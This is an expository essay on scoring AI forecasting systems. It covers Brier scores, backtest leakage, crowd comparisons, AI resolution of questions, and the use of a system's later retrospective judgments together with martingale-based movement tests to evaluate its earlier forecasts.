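# Evaluating AI predictions by their consistency with the same system's later retrospective judgments

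## Why AI forecasts are hard to score

An AI forecaster is a program, now nearly always a large language model with a search tool, that assigns probabilities to future events. Early in 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked more than a hundred such programs whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Judging a forecast of, say, 20 percent requires comparing it with something else, normally what happened.

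Settling a question by finding out what happened is called resolution, and it takes care. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in that tournament. Resolution can be automated, but a search-based checker in earlier work by Daniel Paleka's group at ETH Zurich got between 1 and 5 percent of the answers wrong.

### Scoring one forecast, and many

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) includes an example from the US Senate race in Iowa in November 2026. It was published by Good Judgment, a company that recruits forecasters with strong track records, whom it calls Superforecasters. The day before the vote, they gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52 percent chance of winning. Turek won,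 so the forecast scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23. Had he lost, it would have scored (0.52 − 0)² = 0.27. The forecast from the prediction market Polymarket was 43 percent, which scored 0.32 and would have scored 0.18 after a loss. Answering 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so the Superforecasters scored only slightly better than that even though they favored the winner.

People still trust this rule because forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. Suppose an event has probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the forecaster, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second term is due to luck, and for an even race it is 0.25, while misjudging the odds by ten percentage points adds only 0.01. A single score therefore gives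 almost no information about skill, so evaluators average over hundreds of questions.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without any insight. Calibration only requires that events given a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each a 1 percent chance of becoming pope. One of the hundred does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and half a percent to each of the rest. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10 percent predictions came true, but the forecast is plainly more useful. It also has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.0085 against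 0.0099.

The average Brier score can rank forecasters in the wrong order for anyone who cares mostly about rare disasters. Paleka and colleagues consider a test made half of coin-flip questions and half of rare events with a 5 percent base rate. They calculate that perfect foresight about the rare events earns an average of about 0.125, while a moderate improvement on the coin flips earns about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better.

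### Waiting

The straightforward way to evaluate a forecaster is to ask it questions about future events, wait, and score its forecasts as the questions resolve. The outcomes cannot leak to the forecaster because they do not exist yet.

Forecasts take time to score, so a developer who changes a prompt today learns a few months later whether the change helped. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes how, in the company's own work on a forecaster, the news, the mix of questions and the rival systems have all changed by the time the scores arrive, and nobody can run the old prompt on last quarter for comparison. A tournament season also yields only a few hundred questions. FutureSearch needed 1,810 to measure its lead of 0.010 over its strongest single-model rival to within about 0.003 either way, and halving that margin of error would take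 four times as many.

Even a few hundred questions may provide less information than their number suggests, because their outcomes are correlated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that must forecast American politics in 2025 using only information from before the 2024 presidential election. An honest system averages over both possible winners, but a system can also gamble by picking one winner and answering every other question as if that result were certain. This gives it a roughly even chance of a very good or a very bad score. A ranking of dozens of systems on one such period will probably have a lucky gambler near the top.

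Waiting for outcomes favours questions that resolve early. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment notes that only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasting, have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. A forecast about 2036 can't be scored until 2036, when the system that made it will be obsolete.

### Backtesting

Backtesting avoids the wait by asking a system to forecast events that have already resolved, using only information from before they happened. FutureSearch runs its agent on 1,907 resolved questions in hours, for about $2,000, and can repeat the run after every change with everything else held fixed. The company also reports that rankings from its backtests track rankings on live questions.

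All of this depends on keeping the later information out, and it gets in by several routes.

Search can leak later information to an AI that is being tested on past events. Search engines let a user restrict results by date, but pages can change without their stated date changing, and sidebars and comments carry current news. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even when every page is old, the order of the results can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 returned pages about US politics high in the results, though the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search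 for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 brought up the city's Institute of Virology.

Training data is the other main route. If a model's training text runs past the event, the model can recall the answer. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model asked today who will win the 2022 football World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty. The test then rewards memory rather than foresight. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but the date is only a guide. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they added a line to its instructions moving the cutoff to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a visit in October.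 Telling a model to ignore an outcome it has learned does not reliably make it answer as if it didn't know, either.

The choice of questions can give the answer away too. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if she has already died. A system that realises it is being backtested can therefore answer no without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10 percent of those in a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues.

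Careful design can prevent much of the leakage in backtests. Ye and colleagues froze an archive of some 18 million Reddit posts and comments with exact timestamps, let models read only text written before a chosen date, and used only models older than the questions. Search still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179, so leakage did not account for all of the benefit of search in earlier backtests. FutureSearch does something similar with a frozen copy of web pages.

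None of this helps with ten-year questions. To backtest one in December 2026, a tester would need a system with no knowledge of anything after December 2016, but every current model has learned from text written throughout the decade since. The longest clean backtest runs from the end of a model's training data to the present, and Paleka and colleagues note that this period is shrinking as developers train on data closer and closer to release. In HINDCAST, the median gap between the forecast date and the market's close was 23 days. Researchers have begun to train models from scratch on old text alone, and such a model could fairly be tested on the following ten years. But its score wouldn't show how well the far more capable model whose forecasts people want to use would do.

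### Comparison with human crowds

An evaluator can compare a system's forecasts with people's forecasts instead of waiting for the outcome. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms publish running crowd probabilities for thousands of open questions, so the comparison can be made the same day. Crowd forecasts are a reasonable benchmark. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

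AI forecasts are hard to score because a system that copies the market price will match the crowd perfectly while contributing nothing. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose openly giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring only what the system adds. Dominus (2026) reviewed the ForecastBench results as of 11 August and found 442 forecasters that had scored worse than the market price they were given, and none that reliably beat it.

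Scoring AI forecasts by their closeness to the crowd's also cannot reward a system for being more accurate than the crowd. A system that is right when the crowd is wrong loses marks, and this matters more as systems approach or pass human accuracy. Most questions people would like to ask have no crowd forecast to compare against.

### AI forecasters and expert humans in late 2026

How AI systems compare with the best human forecasters is disputed, though the range of disagreement is now narrow. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still slightly more accurate than every language model on ForecastBench. By July 2026, the same organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, had revised that assessment. Its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*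 lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

Good Judgment disputes the claim that AI systems have reached parity with superforecasters, though it has a stake because it owns the Superforecaster trademark. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the newer systems have answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls parity an interesting hypothesis until both sides answer the same questions at the same time. The institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with age, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

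Metaculus puts the same questions to humans and AI programs, and hides the humans' answers from the programs. The human team is ten "Pros" with excellent records on the platform. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the programs' probability for what happened divided by the Pros' probability, so zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best programs scored −20, meaning it gave roughly 18 percent less probability to what happened than the Pros did. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

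Others go further. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, holds that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer cup in August. Hatch would answer that Metaculus Pros are not Superforecasters, which is true, but it is hard to believe that the two groups differ greatly in skill. The best AI systems are about as good as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months, and the remaining difference is too small to measure with one season's questions. Alexander says that humans and AI systems both keep failing on questions about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that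 year, and when AI solved one, their forecast received a Brier score of 0.90.

### Questions that waiting never settles

Some questions have no resolution date. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would hurt the economy. Whether the economy will be bad in 2027 *if* the Democrats win is a question that will resolve if they do win, but the answer won't show whether their victory caused the damage. A bad economy may be the reason they win and may then continue for other reasons, so the answer could be yes even if the election result made no difference. Prediction markets can't settle the causal question, because they can only pay out on observable outcomes, and nobody can observe the same year with the other party in office.

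A conditional forecast can't be checked against an outcome if its condition is never met. If a vaccine mandate never passes, for example, nobody can observe what it would have done to mortality.

Unlike real events, simulations can be run more than once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) pause a simulated epidemic on day 20 and ask models how many more people will catch the disease if a given share of the population gets a vaccine. They then replay the epidemic a thousand times with the vaccine and a thousand times without it, which directly shows the vaccine's effect. In their strategy-game and city simulations, replays also show the true probability of an event, which a single real outcome cannot. For example, Turek's victory does not show whether 52 percent was the right probability the day before the vote.

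The proposal is to ask the same system the question again later, when it has more information, and compare the two answers. Unlike a check that forecasts made at the same time are consistent with each other, this comparison uses what the system has learned since the first answer. Evaluators could start comparing answers to a question about 2036 within months, and they would have at least something to compare for questions that will never be resolved.

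## What is compared: the forecast, the later judgment and the system that makes both

The evaluation compares a forecast with a retrospective judgment. A forecast is the probability a system gives to a stated event before anyone knows the outcome. A retrospective judgment is anything the same system outputs later, with more information, about the question or its earlier answer. Retrospective judgments include at least five kinds of answer, and a system can be "the same" in three ways.

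The forecast is simpler than the later judgment, but along with the number, an evaluator needs the exact wording of the question, the date, the version of the system and the pages it read. The pages matter because the web changes. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* points out that nobody can reproduce a forecast on a live question once the world has changed. Any later analysis of what went wrong is then open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was.

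### Five kinds of later judgment

Suppose a city council asks an AI system in January 2027 whether its new tram line will carry paying passengers by the end of 2028. The system gives a probability of 70 percent and advises the council to end the replacement bus service in December 2028. A tunnel floods late in 2027, and the line opens in March 2029. Over this period, the council could ask the system five different questions.

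| Later judgment | Question | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forecast | Will the line open by the end of 2028? | January 2028 | 40 percent |
| Verdict | Did the line open by the end of 2028? | April 2029 | No |
| Hindsight probability | What chance did the evidence of January 2027 support? | April 2029 | 60 percent |
| Recollection | What chance did you give in January 2027? | April 2029 | 55 percent |
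| Evaluation | How good was the advice about the buses, out of 10? | April 2029 | 3 |

The new forecast is 30 points below the old one, but both could be right because the flood was new information. Comparing them tests whether the system revises for good reasons and by sensible amounts. One revision is rarely enough to tell, so an evaluator has to look for patterns across many questions, such as forecasts that nearly always fall. The council can ask for a new forecast long before the deadline.

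The verdict gives the first forecast a Brier score of 0.70² = 0.49. If the system has read the record correctly, ordinary resolution would give the same score. The score measures accuracy, but luck also affects it a good deal.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, object to judging a forecast by the final outcome. A rational forecaster at an earlier date had to leave room for other outcomes, so scoring against the actual one penalises justified uncertainty. This is true of single questions, but the luck averages out over many, which makes the outcome a noisy but fair standard.

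A hindsight probability is an estimate of *q*, the right probability. It helps separate the part of the expected Brier score due to misjudgment, (*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the forecast, from the part due to luck. If *q* is 60 percent and the forecast was off by 10 percentage points, misjudgment added only 0.01 to the system's expected score, and the remaining 0.24 was unavoidable.

Anyone who asks for a hindsight probability has to specify which evidence counts. Suppose a public survey from 2026 had warned of water in the tunnel, and the system's search missed it. Then 70 percent may have been reasonable given what the system had read, and 60 percent given what it could have read. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research difficulty, the difficulty of finding better information, from judgment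 difficulty, the difficulty of predicting well from the information at hand. Either kind of difficulty could have produced the ten-point gap.

A hindsight probability is a system's opinion about what it should have forecast at a past date. The system has later information and must set it aside, which is hard to do once it knows the outcome. A hindsight probability is easy to confuse with a backtest such as *HINDCAST*, which measures the forecast a model would have made at a past date by withholding everything written since.

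The recollection of 55 percent is wrong, since the system said 70. A recollection tests memory or access to records, not the quality of the forecast. A language model without a log of its earlier sessions can only guess what it would have said. If someone used the recollection in place of the log, the council would find a gap of 5 points between the forecast and the hindsight probability, when the real gap is 10.

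The evaluation, 3 out of 10, is a rating rather than a probability, so subtracting it from 70 percent would be meaningless. To have something to compare it with, the council would have needed a matching number in January 2027, such as the system's guess at how it would later rate the advice.

The arguments for a forecast can also be evaluated later, separately from the forecast itself. A system might have doubted the tram line's opening date because it expected a strike, and been right only because of the flood. The benchmark in *WorldReasoner* (2026) tests for this by comparing a forecaster's reasoning with a "hindsight graph", a map of the events that led to the outcome, made after the outcome is known. Human annotators check each event's accuracy, timing, sources and causal relevance. The strengths of the causal links are still approximate, so reasoning that scores highly agrees with hindsight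 but may not have identified the true causes.

### Three senses of "the same system"

An AI forecaster consists of a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), a prompt and usually a search tool. The cleanest comparison keeps all of these the same and changes only the evidence. Yuan and colleagues ask a model a question and tell it the date the question was posted. They then ask again with a later date and a news item from that date, without showing the model its first answer. What the model learned in training affects both answers, so Yuan and colleagues expect that influence to largely cancel, leaving the effect of the news. But a mistaken belief in the weights cancels too, so the comparison will not reveal it.

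The same system can also give different answers to the same prompt. Bosse and colleagues gave two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro identical prompts to find out whether events had happened, and the copies gave different answers on 70 of 1,499 questions. An evaluator therefore needs several answers at each date to tell a real revision from random variation.

If the system keeps notes, it may read its forecast before making the later judgment. The comparison then tests how well the system revises an earlier answer. It also becomes easier to pass, because the system can repeat that answer.

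A trial with a human judge shows how much notes can matter. In *Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand judged eight claims from a book on the Industrial Revolution. A week later she reread her notes on six of them and judged those again, and her answers were highly consistent. Before starting her research, she had spent three minutes on each claim predicting what her own opinion would be after ten more hours of work. Those predictions scored about as badly as giving a 5 percent chance to something that then happens. With her notes, she turned her beliefs into numbers consistently, but she could not predict her own later opinion. The trial covered only one person and a handful of claims, but an AI system could show the same combination, and an evaluator who checked only whether it gave consistent answers when it had its notes would miss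 the poor predictions.

For a question about 2036, the only version of "the same system" still in use may be a successor model with different weights. The successor will know more and probably reason better, so any disagreement with the original forecast combines the effects of new evidence and a new model.

Bosse and colleagues used a method that can separate the two. In October 2025 they had OpenAI's GPT-5 research each question on the web and stored the results. They then asked several models for a probability based on stored research, telling each model that it was still the day of the research. Working from the same GPT-5 research, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later, scored 0.134, so changing the model alone improved the score by 0.015. These models come from different companies, but the method would work equally well for a model and its successor.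 It works best while the question is still open, because the training data of a successor trained after the event may include the answer.

### Whether a later verdict is only resolution

For a concrete question like the one about the tram line, an AI's later judgment is ordinary question resolution, done by an AI instead of a person. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggested using AI to generate and resolve forecasting questions in bulk. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch have since done so. Their system wrote 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents searched the web for each answer, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as a tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

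An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. One yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two questions should have been annulled. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 9.8 percent. The manual work took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would have taken more than 300 hours. Resolution by people also has problems. FutureSearch estimates that roughly 8 percent of Metaculus questions are annulled, and describes disputes over resolution at the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi as endemic.

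The AI agents are weakest at establishing that something did not happen. A lack of news reports is enough to conclude that the United States did not attack Greenland, because everyone would have heard about an attack. It is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury did not add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list between mid-October and the end of December. The Gemini agents got the sanctions question wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that the Treasury hadn't done so.

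Another question was whether the US transport department would list certain grants on its website during the same period. Gemini checked the current page and treated a "last updated" date within the period as sufficient evidence. Depending on its prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

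Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in the study, on questions resolved mostly by Gemini 3 Pro agents. A model that treats a lack of reports as a no when it judges may also lean towards no when it forecasts, and its forecasts would then get credit for its mistaken judgments. The effect is probably small here. If 2 percent of questions were resolved incorrectly, as in the hand-checked sample, Gemini's forecasts on those questions would have to be almost 40 points closer to the recorded answer than GPT-5's, on average, to explain its whole lead over GPT-5.

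AI verdicts on concrete events are therefore accurate enough for most scoring, but like any resolution, they require that the deadline has passed and that what happened left a record. New forecasts and hindsight probabilities require neither. Some verdicts, such as one on how much the tram line added to the city's economy, can't be checked against a record, so they remain estimates however much time passes.

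### Gooen's proposal

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argues that existing AI technology could support strategic analysis comparable to that of human intellectuals. A common objection is that AI improves mainly at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, whereas strategic advice is hard to check. Gooen lists partial checks, including performance in strategy games such as Civilization 5, forecasting ability, the internal consistency of arguments, and comparisons between models of different sizes.

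When a reader asked how to validate an AI's strategic advice, Gooen suggested using future AI systems to judge current ones. An AI or a person would recommend a strategy today. In ten years, the most trusted AI evaluator would rate the strategy's strength on a numerical scale, and forecasting systems would predict that rating now. Instead of fixing a date, the organisers could wait for an AI they consider good enough to judge.

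In the tram example, the council would receive a predicted rating for the bus advice in January 2027, say 6 out of 10, before the actual rating of 3. This gives the evaluation the earlier number it lacked. The adviser, the forecaster and the judge can be different systems, so the proposal is broader than asking one system to review its own answers. The council must still wait for the final score, but it can use the predicted rating immediately, and the forecasters have a reason to be accurate if they expect the judge to rate the advice later. Self-resolving markets would remove the final judge and pay forecasters according to a later forecast instead.

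In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen concludes that a judge needs roughly the information the forecasters had and can skip further research. His example is a trusted judge who estimates how much a policy added to GDP over ten years. The forecasters share their evidence in comments as they predict, and the judge reads it all and so starts from their combined estimate. Further research may change the judge's final estimate, *J*, but if the forecasters are well calibrated, the expected value of *J* given their information, *I*, is still their own estimate. The extra research therefore makes the result more variable without changing what the forecasters should say.

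The argument assumes calibration, which Gooen acknowledges is not guaranteed. If every forecaster underestimates the policy in the same way, a judge who adds no information may well repeat the mistake. A judge who learns more requires more resources and produces noisier results, but has a better chance of catching a shared error, which justifies accepting a lot of noise when evaluating AI forecasters.

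The trial with Van Nostrand tested this arrangement with people. Before she did her research, 19 forecasters predicted what she would conclude. Their combined predictions scored about as well as giving a 70 percent chance to something that then happens, far better than her own three-minute guesses. A second group, recruited from an online platform for paid tasks, did about as badly as her guesses. The forecasters did not know which claims she would check, so they had to try on all of them. In principle, one judge could motivate honest forecasts on a hundred claims while checking only ten.

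The result is encouraging but limited. Before judging, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, but not their probabilities or opinions, so the forecasters may have influenced the conclusions they were trying to predict. The predictions also cost about 20 percent more than asking her directly.

If an AI were to judge the forecasts ten years from now, forecasters would partly be predicting its values, because nobody knows which AI people will trust most in 2037 or how it will weigh a cheaper bus service against a more reliable one. The 19 forecasters did not face this difficulty, since they knew that Van Nostrand would be the judge and could read her earlier work. The second group did not know this, which may be one reason it did so badly.

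a16z crypto's *AI judges scale prediction markets* describes the opposite approach, in which a market names the exact model and prompt that will decide its outcome on the day it opens. Traders can then inspect the judge in advance. Over ten years, though, the judge would gain only new evidence, and its reasoning would stay at the level of the day the market opened. That is a reasonable trade for a question about an election result. For strategic advice it gives up the main attraction of Gooen's idea, which is that future AI systems should be better judges than present ones.

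Gooen announced in June 2026 that the institute was moving into maintenance mode, so others may have to run the experiment.

### Studies that come close

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have carried out all three steps of the check: recording a system's forecasts, asking the same system again later, and testing whether the comparison shows which forecasts were worse.

Yuan and colleagues come closest to testing a model's forecast against its own later answer. They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item, and measured how far each item moved a model's forecast. But they compared the model's revision with the Metaculus crowd's revision over the same period, and didn't use the model's later answer to test its earlier one.

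*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests a model against its own answers. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view, and the test is whether the belief implied by those answers drifts in a predictable direction. However, the later answers come from the same run, and the model receives no new outside information between them.

Most research on the consistency of AI forecasts examines forecasts made at one moment, so an evaluator can check immediately whether the answers to related questions fit together. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) extends this work by adjusting related forecasts until they are consistent, while trying not to make them less accurate. Recursive forecasting, which would train a model to match its own later judgments, compares answers over time, but to improve the forecaster rather than to evaluate it.

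Bosse and colleagues had most of what a full test would need, including dated forecasts, stored research and resolutions for 1,499 questions. They could have asked GPT-5 to forecast again in late November 2025, with fresh research, while many of the questions were still open. They could then have used the January resolutions to check whether the forecasts GPT-5 revised most were the ones that scored worst.

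## How a rational forecaster's beliefs should change over time

A good forecaster will often disagree with its own earlier forecast. Suppose a system gives a bill a 60 percent chance of becoming law, and a committee votes on the bill next week. The system gives approval and rejection a 50 percent chance each. Its forecast will rise to 90 percent if the committee approves the bill and fall to 30 percent if it doesn't. Either way, next week's forecast will differ from today's by 30 points, though neither forecast has to be wrong.

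A system that ignored the vote and repeated 60 percent would agree with itself perfectly, so if an evaluator rewarded agreement, the best strategy would be to ignore new evidence. Probability theory sets a different standard, which allows a revision of almost any size on one question but constrains the average direction and size of revisions over many questions.

### The martingale property

Let *H* be the event in question, and let *E*₁ to *E*ₙ be the different things the forecaster might learn by next week, exactly one of which it will learn. By the law of total probability,

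*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*₁)*P*(*H* | *E*₁) + … + *P*(*E*ₙ)*P*(*H* | *E*ₙ),

where *P*(*H* | *E*₁) is the probability of *H* given that *E*₁ is true. A rational forecaster that learns *E*₁ adopts *P*(*H* | *E*₁) as its new forecast, a rule that philosophers call conditionalization. The right-hand side is therefore the average of all the forecasts it might make next week, weighted by how likely it is to make each one. That average equals today's forecast. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. For the bill, ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6.

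If the system expected next week's forecast to be lower on average, it would already have a reason to lower today's. An evaluator can partly test this today by asking the system for the chance of each committee result and the forecast it would make after each one, but must wait to see whether the system actually revises its forecast that way.

The martingale property concerns the average revision, which can be very different from the typical one. For example, a set of questions might ask whether various volcanoes will erupt by the end of the year, where each has a 20 percent chance spread evenly over the months. For four out of five questions, there is no eruption, and a rational forecast falls every month from 20 percent to zero. For the fifth, the volcano erupts and the forecast jumps to 100 percent. An evaluator who looked at a handful of these questions would probably see only falling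 forecasts and might diagnose a bias. Forecasts that nearly always fall are a sign of error only if the rare jumps are too few or too small to offset the declines.

### Movement and the fall in uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin use the martingale property to derive a rule about the size of revisions. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast over time, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent and zero for a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. Their rule is that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

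The forecast for the bill changes by 0.3 whichever way the committee votes, so its movement is 0.3² = 0.09. Its uncertainty today is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Next week it will be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 or 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which average 0.15. The expected fall is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09, the same as the movement.

The proof takes two steps. Call today's forecast *p* and the next one *p*′. Multiplying out the brackets gives

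(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

The left-hand side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2*p* − 1 is fixed today, and the expected value of *p* − *p*′ is zero by the martingale property, so the expected value of the whole expression is zero. The same holds for every later revision, and adding the revisions up extends the rule to any period.

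The uncertainty *p*(1 − *p*) is also the expected Brier score of a forecast of *p* when *p* is the right probability. This is the part of the score due to luck. A rational forecaster's average squared revision therefore equals the improvement in Brier score that it should expect from the new information, so large revisions are justified if they bring large gains in accuracy.

No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected total movement is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast. For the bill that is 0.24, whether the news arrives all at once or in a hundred pieces. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the probability that both land heads. The forecast starts at 25 percent. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50 percent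 and then goes to 0 or 100, for a movement of 5/16 either way. The average is 3/16, which equals ¼ × ¾.

On a single question, movement need not equal the reduction in uncertainty. When the tram forecast fell from 70 to 40 percent after the flood, its movement was 0.09, but its uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.24. This is not evidence against the system, because some news makes the future harder to predict.

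### Too much movement and too little

Too much movement means a forecaster keeps changing its mind without getting closer to an answer. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a forecaster whose probability of a Republican win goes from 35 percent to 54, then 78, then 44. The movement is 0.21, but the forecaster is slightly less certain at the end than at the beginning. One such run could be bad luck, but if many questions look like this, the forecasts must be tending back towards 50 percent. The term (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′) shows why, because its average is positive when forecasts above 50 percent tend to fall and forecasts below 50 percent tend to rise.

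In the opposite pattern, beliefs move too little. Forecasts above 50 percent tend to drift further up and those below further down, so the forecaster becomes certain without the changes of mind that real learning usually requires.

Overreaction to news produces too much movement. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance, and a report about it is right four times out of five. A rational forecaster moves to 50 percent after a favourable report and to about 6 percent after an unfavourable one. A forecaster that counts the report twice moves to 80 percent or to about 1.5 percent. Favourable reports arrive 32 percent of the time, so its average later forecast is about 27 percent instead of 20. Its movement is about 40 percent larger than its fall in uncertainty. A forecaster that gives the report too little weight shows too little movement.

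Forecasters can also give their earlier beliefs too little or too much weight. Forgetting part of the earlier evidence, a form of base-rate neglect, causes too much movement, and the effect is large over long periods. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster that slightly underweighted its prior beliefs at every step moved 14 percent too much, while one that underweighted them more heavily moved more than twice as much as it should have. Overweighting earlier beliefs, as in confirmation bias, usually causes too little movement.

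Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. These errors can cancel out, so the beliefs of a forecaster who makes both could still move a normal amount on average. An evaluator should therefore run the test separately for minor and major news, or for early and late revisions.

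### How much data the test needs

Forecasts on a single question can show too much movement only in extreme cases. For a forecast that starts at 50 percent, the expected movement until resolution is 0.25. Because movement can't be negative, that average means it can exceed 5 at most 5 percent of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove tighter limits and estimate from numerical calculations that the true 5 percent cutoff is about 1.3, which is still more movement than a single jump from 0 to 100 percent would produce.

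We can't tell from a single question whether a forecaster's beliefs moved too little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and he has an even chance of getting through the campaign without one. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly. If he wins, the forecast has climbed from 50 to 100 percent in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost nothing, even though the forecaster was rational. In the campaigns where he makes a gaffe, the forecast drops sharply, and these drops bring the average movement up to the level expected of a rational forecaster.

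Averaging over many questions solves most of this problem. The evaluator calculates movement minus the fall in uncertainty for every revision and tests whether the average differs from zero. By Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb, the ordinary statistical test works reasonably well once total movement is at least 3. Thirteen resolved questions that started near 50 percent would be expected to produce that much movement, though detecting a moderate bias takes far more questions.

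Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 people gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20 percent more than they should have. The excess was partly a stable personal trait. Among people who forecast more often than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organisers paid for participation rather than accuracy, so professionals might do better. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5 percent too much during sports events, and about 1 percent too much once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades.

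Random variation in a system's answers also looks like overreaction. If each answer contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, every revision adds an average of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the excess movement. Ten revisions add 0.05, about a fifth of the expected movement for a question that started at 60 percent. The same system would therefore look more erratic if it forecast daily rather than monthly. Averaging ten answers at each date cuts the added movement by nine tenths. But if people will use single answers, the evaluation should include the noise, because it makes those answers less accurate.

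### Prior beliefs and updating

The movement test checks the forecaster's initial beliefs and its response to evidence together. "Expected" in the derivation means an average under the forecaster's own beliefs, whereas an evaluator observes an average over what actually happens. The two match only if the forecaster was right about how likely each piece of news was.

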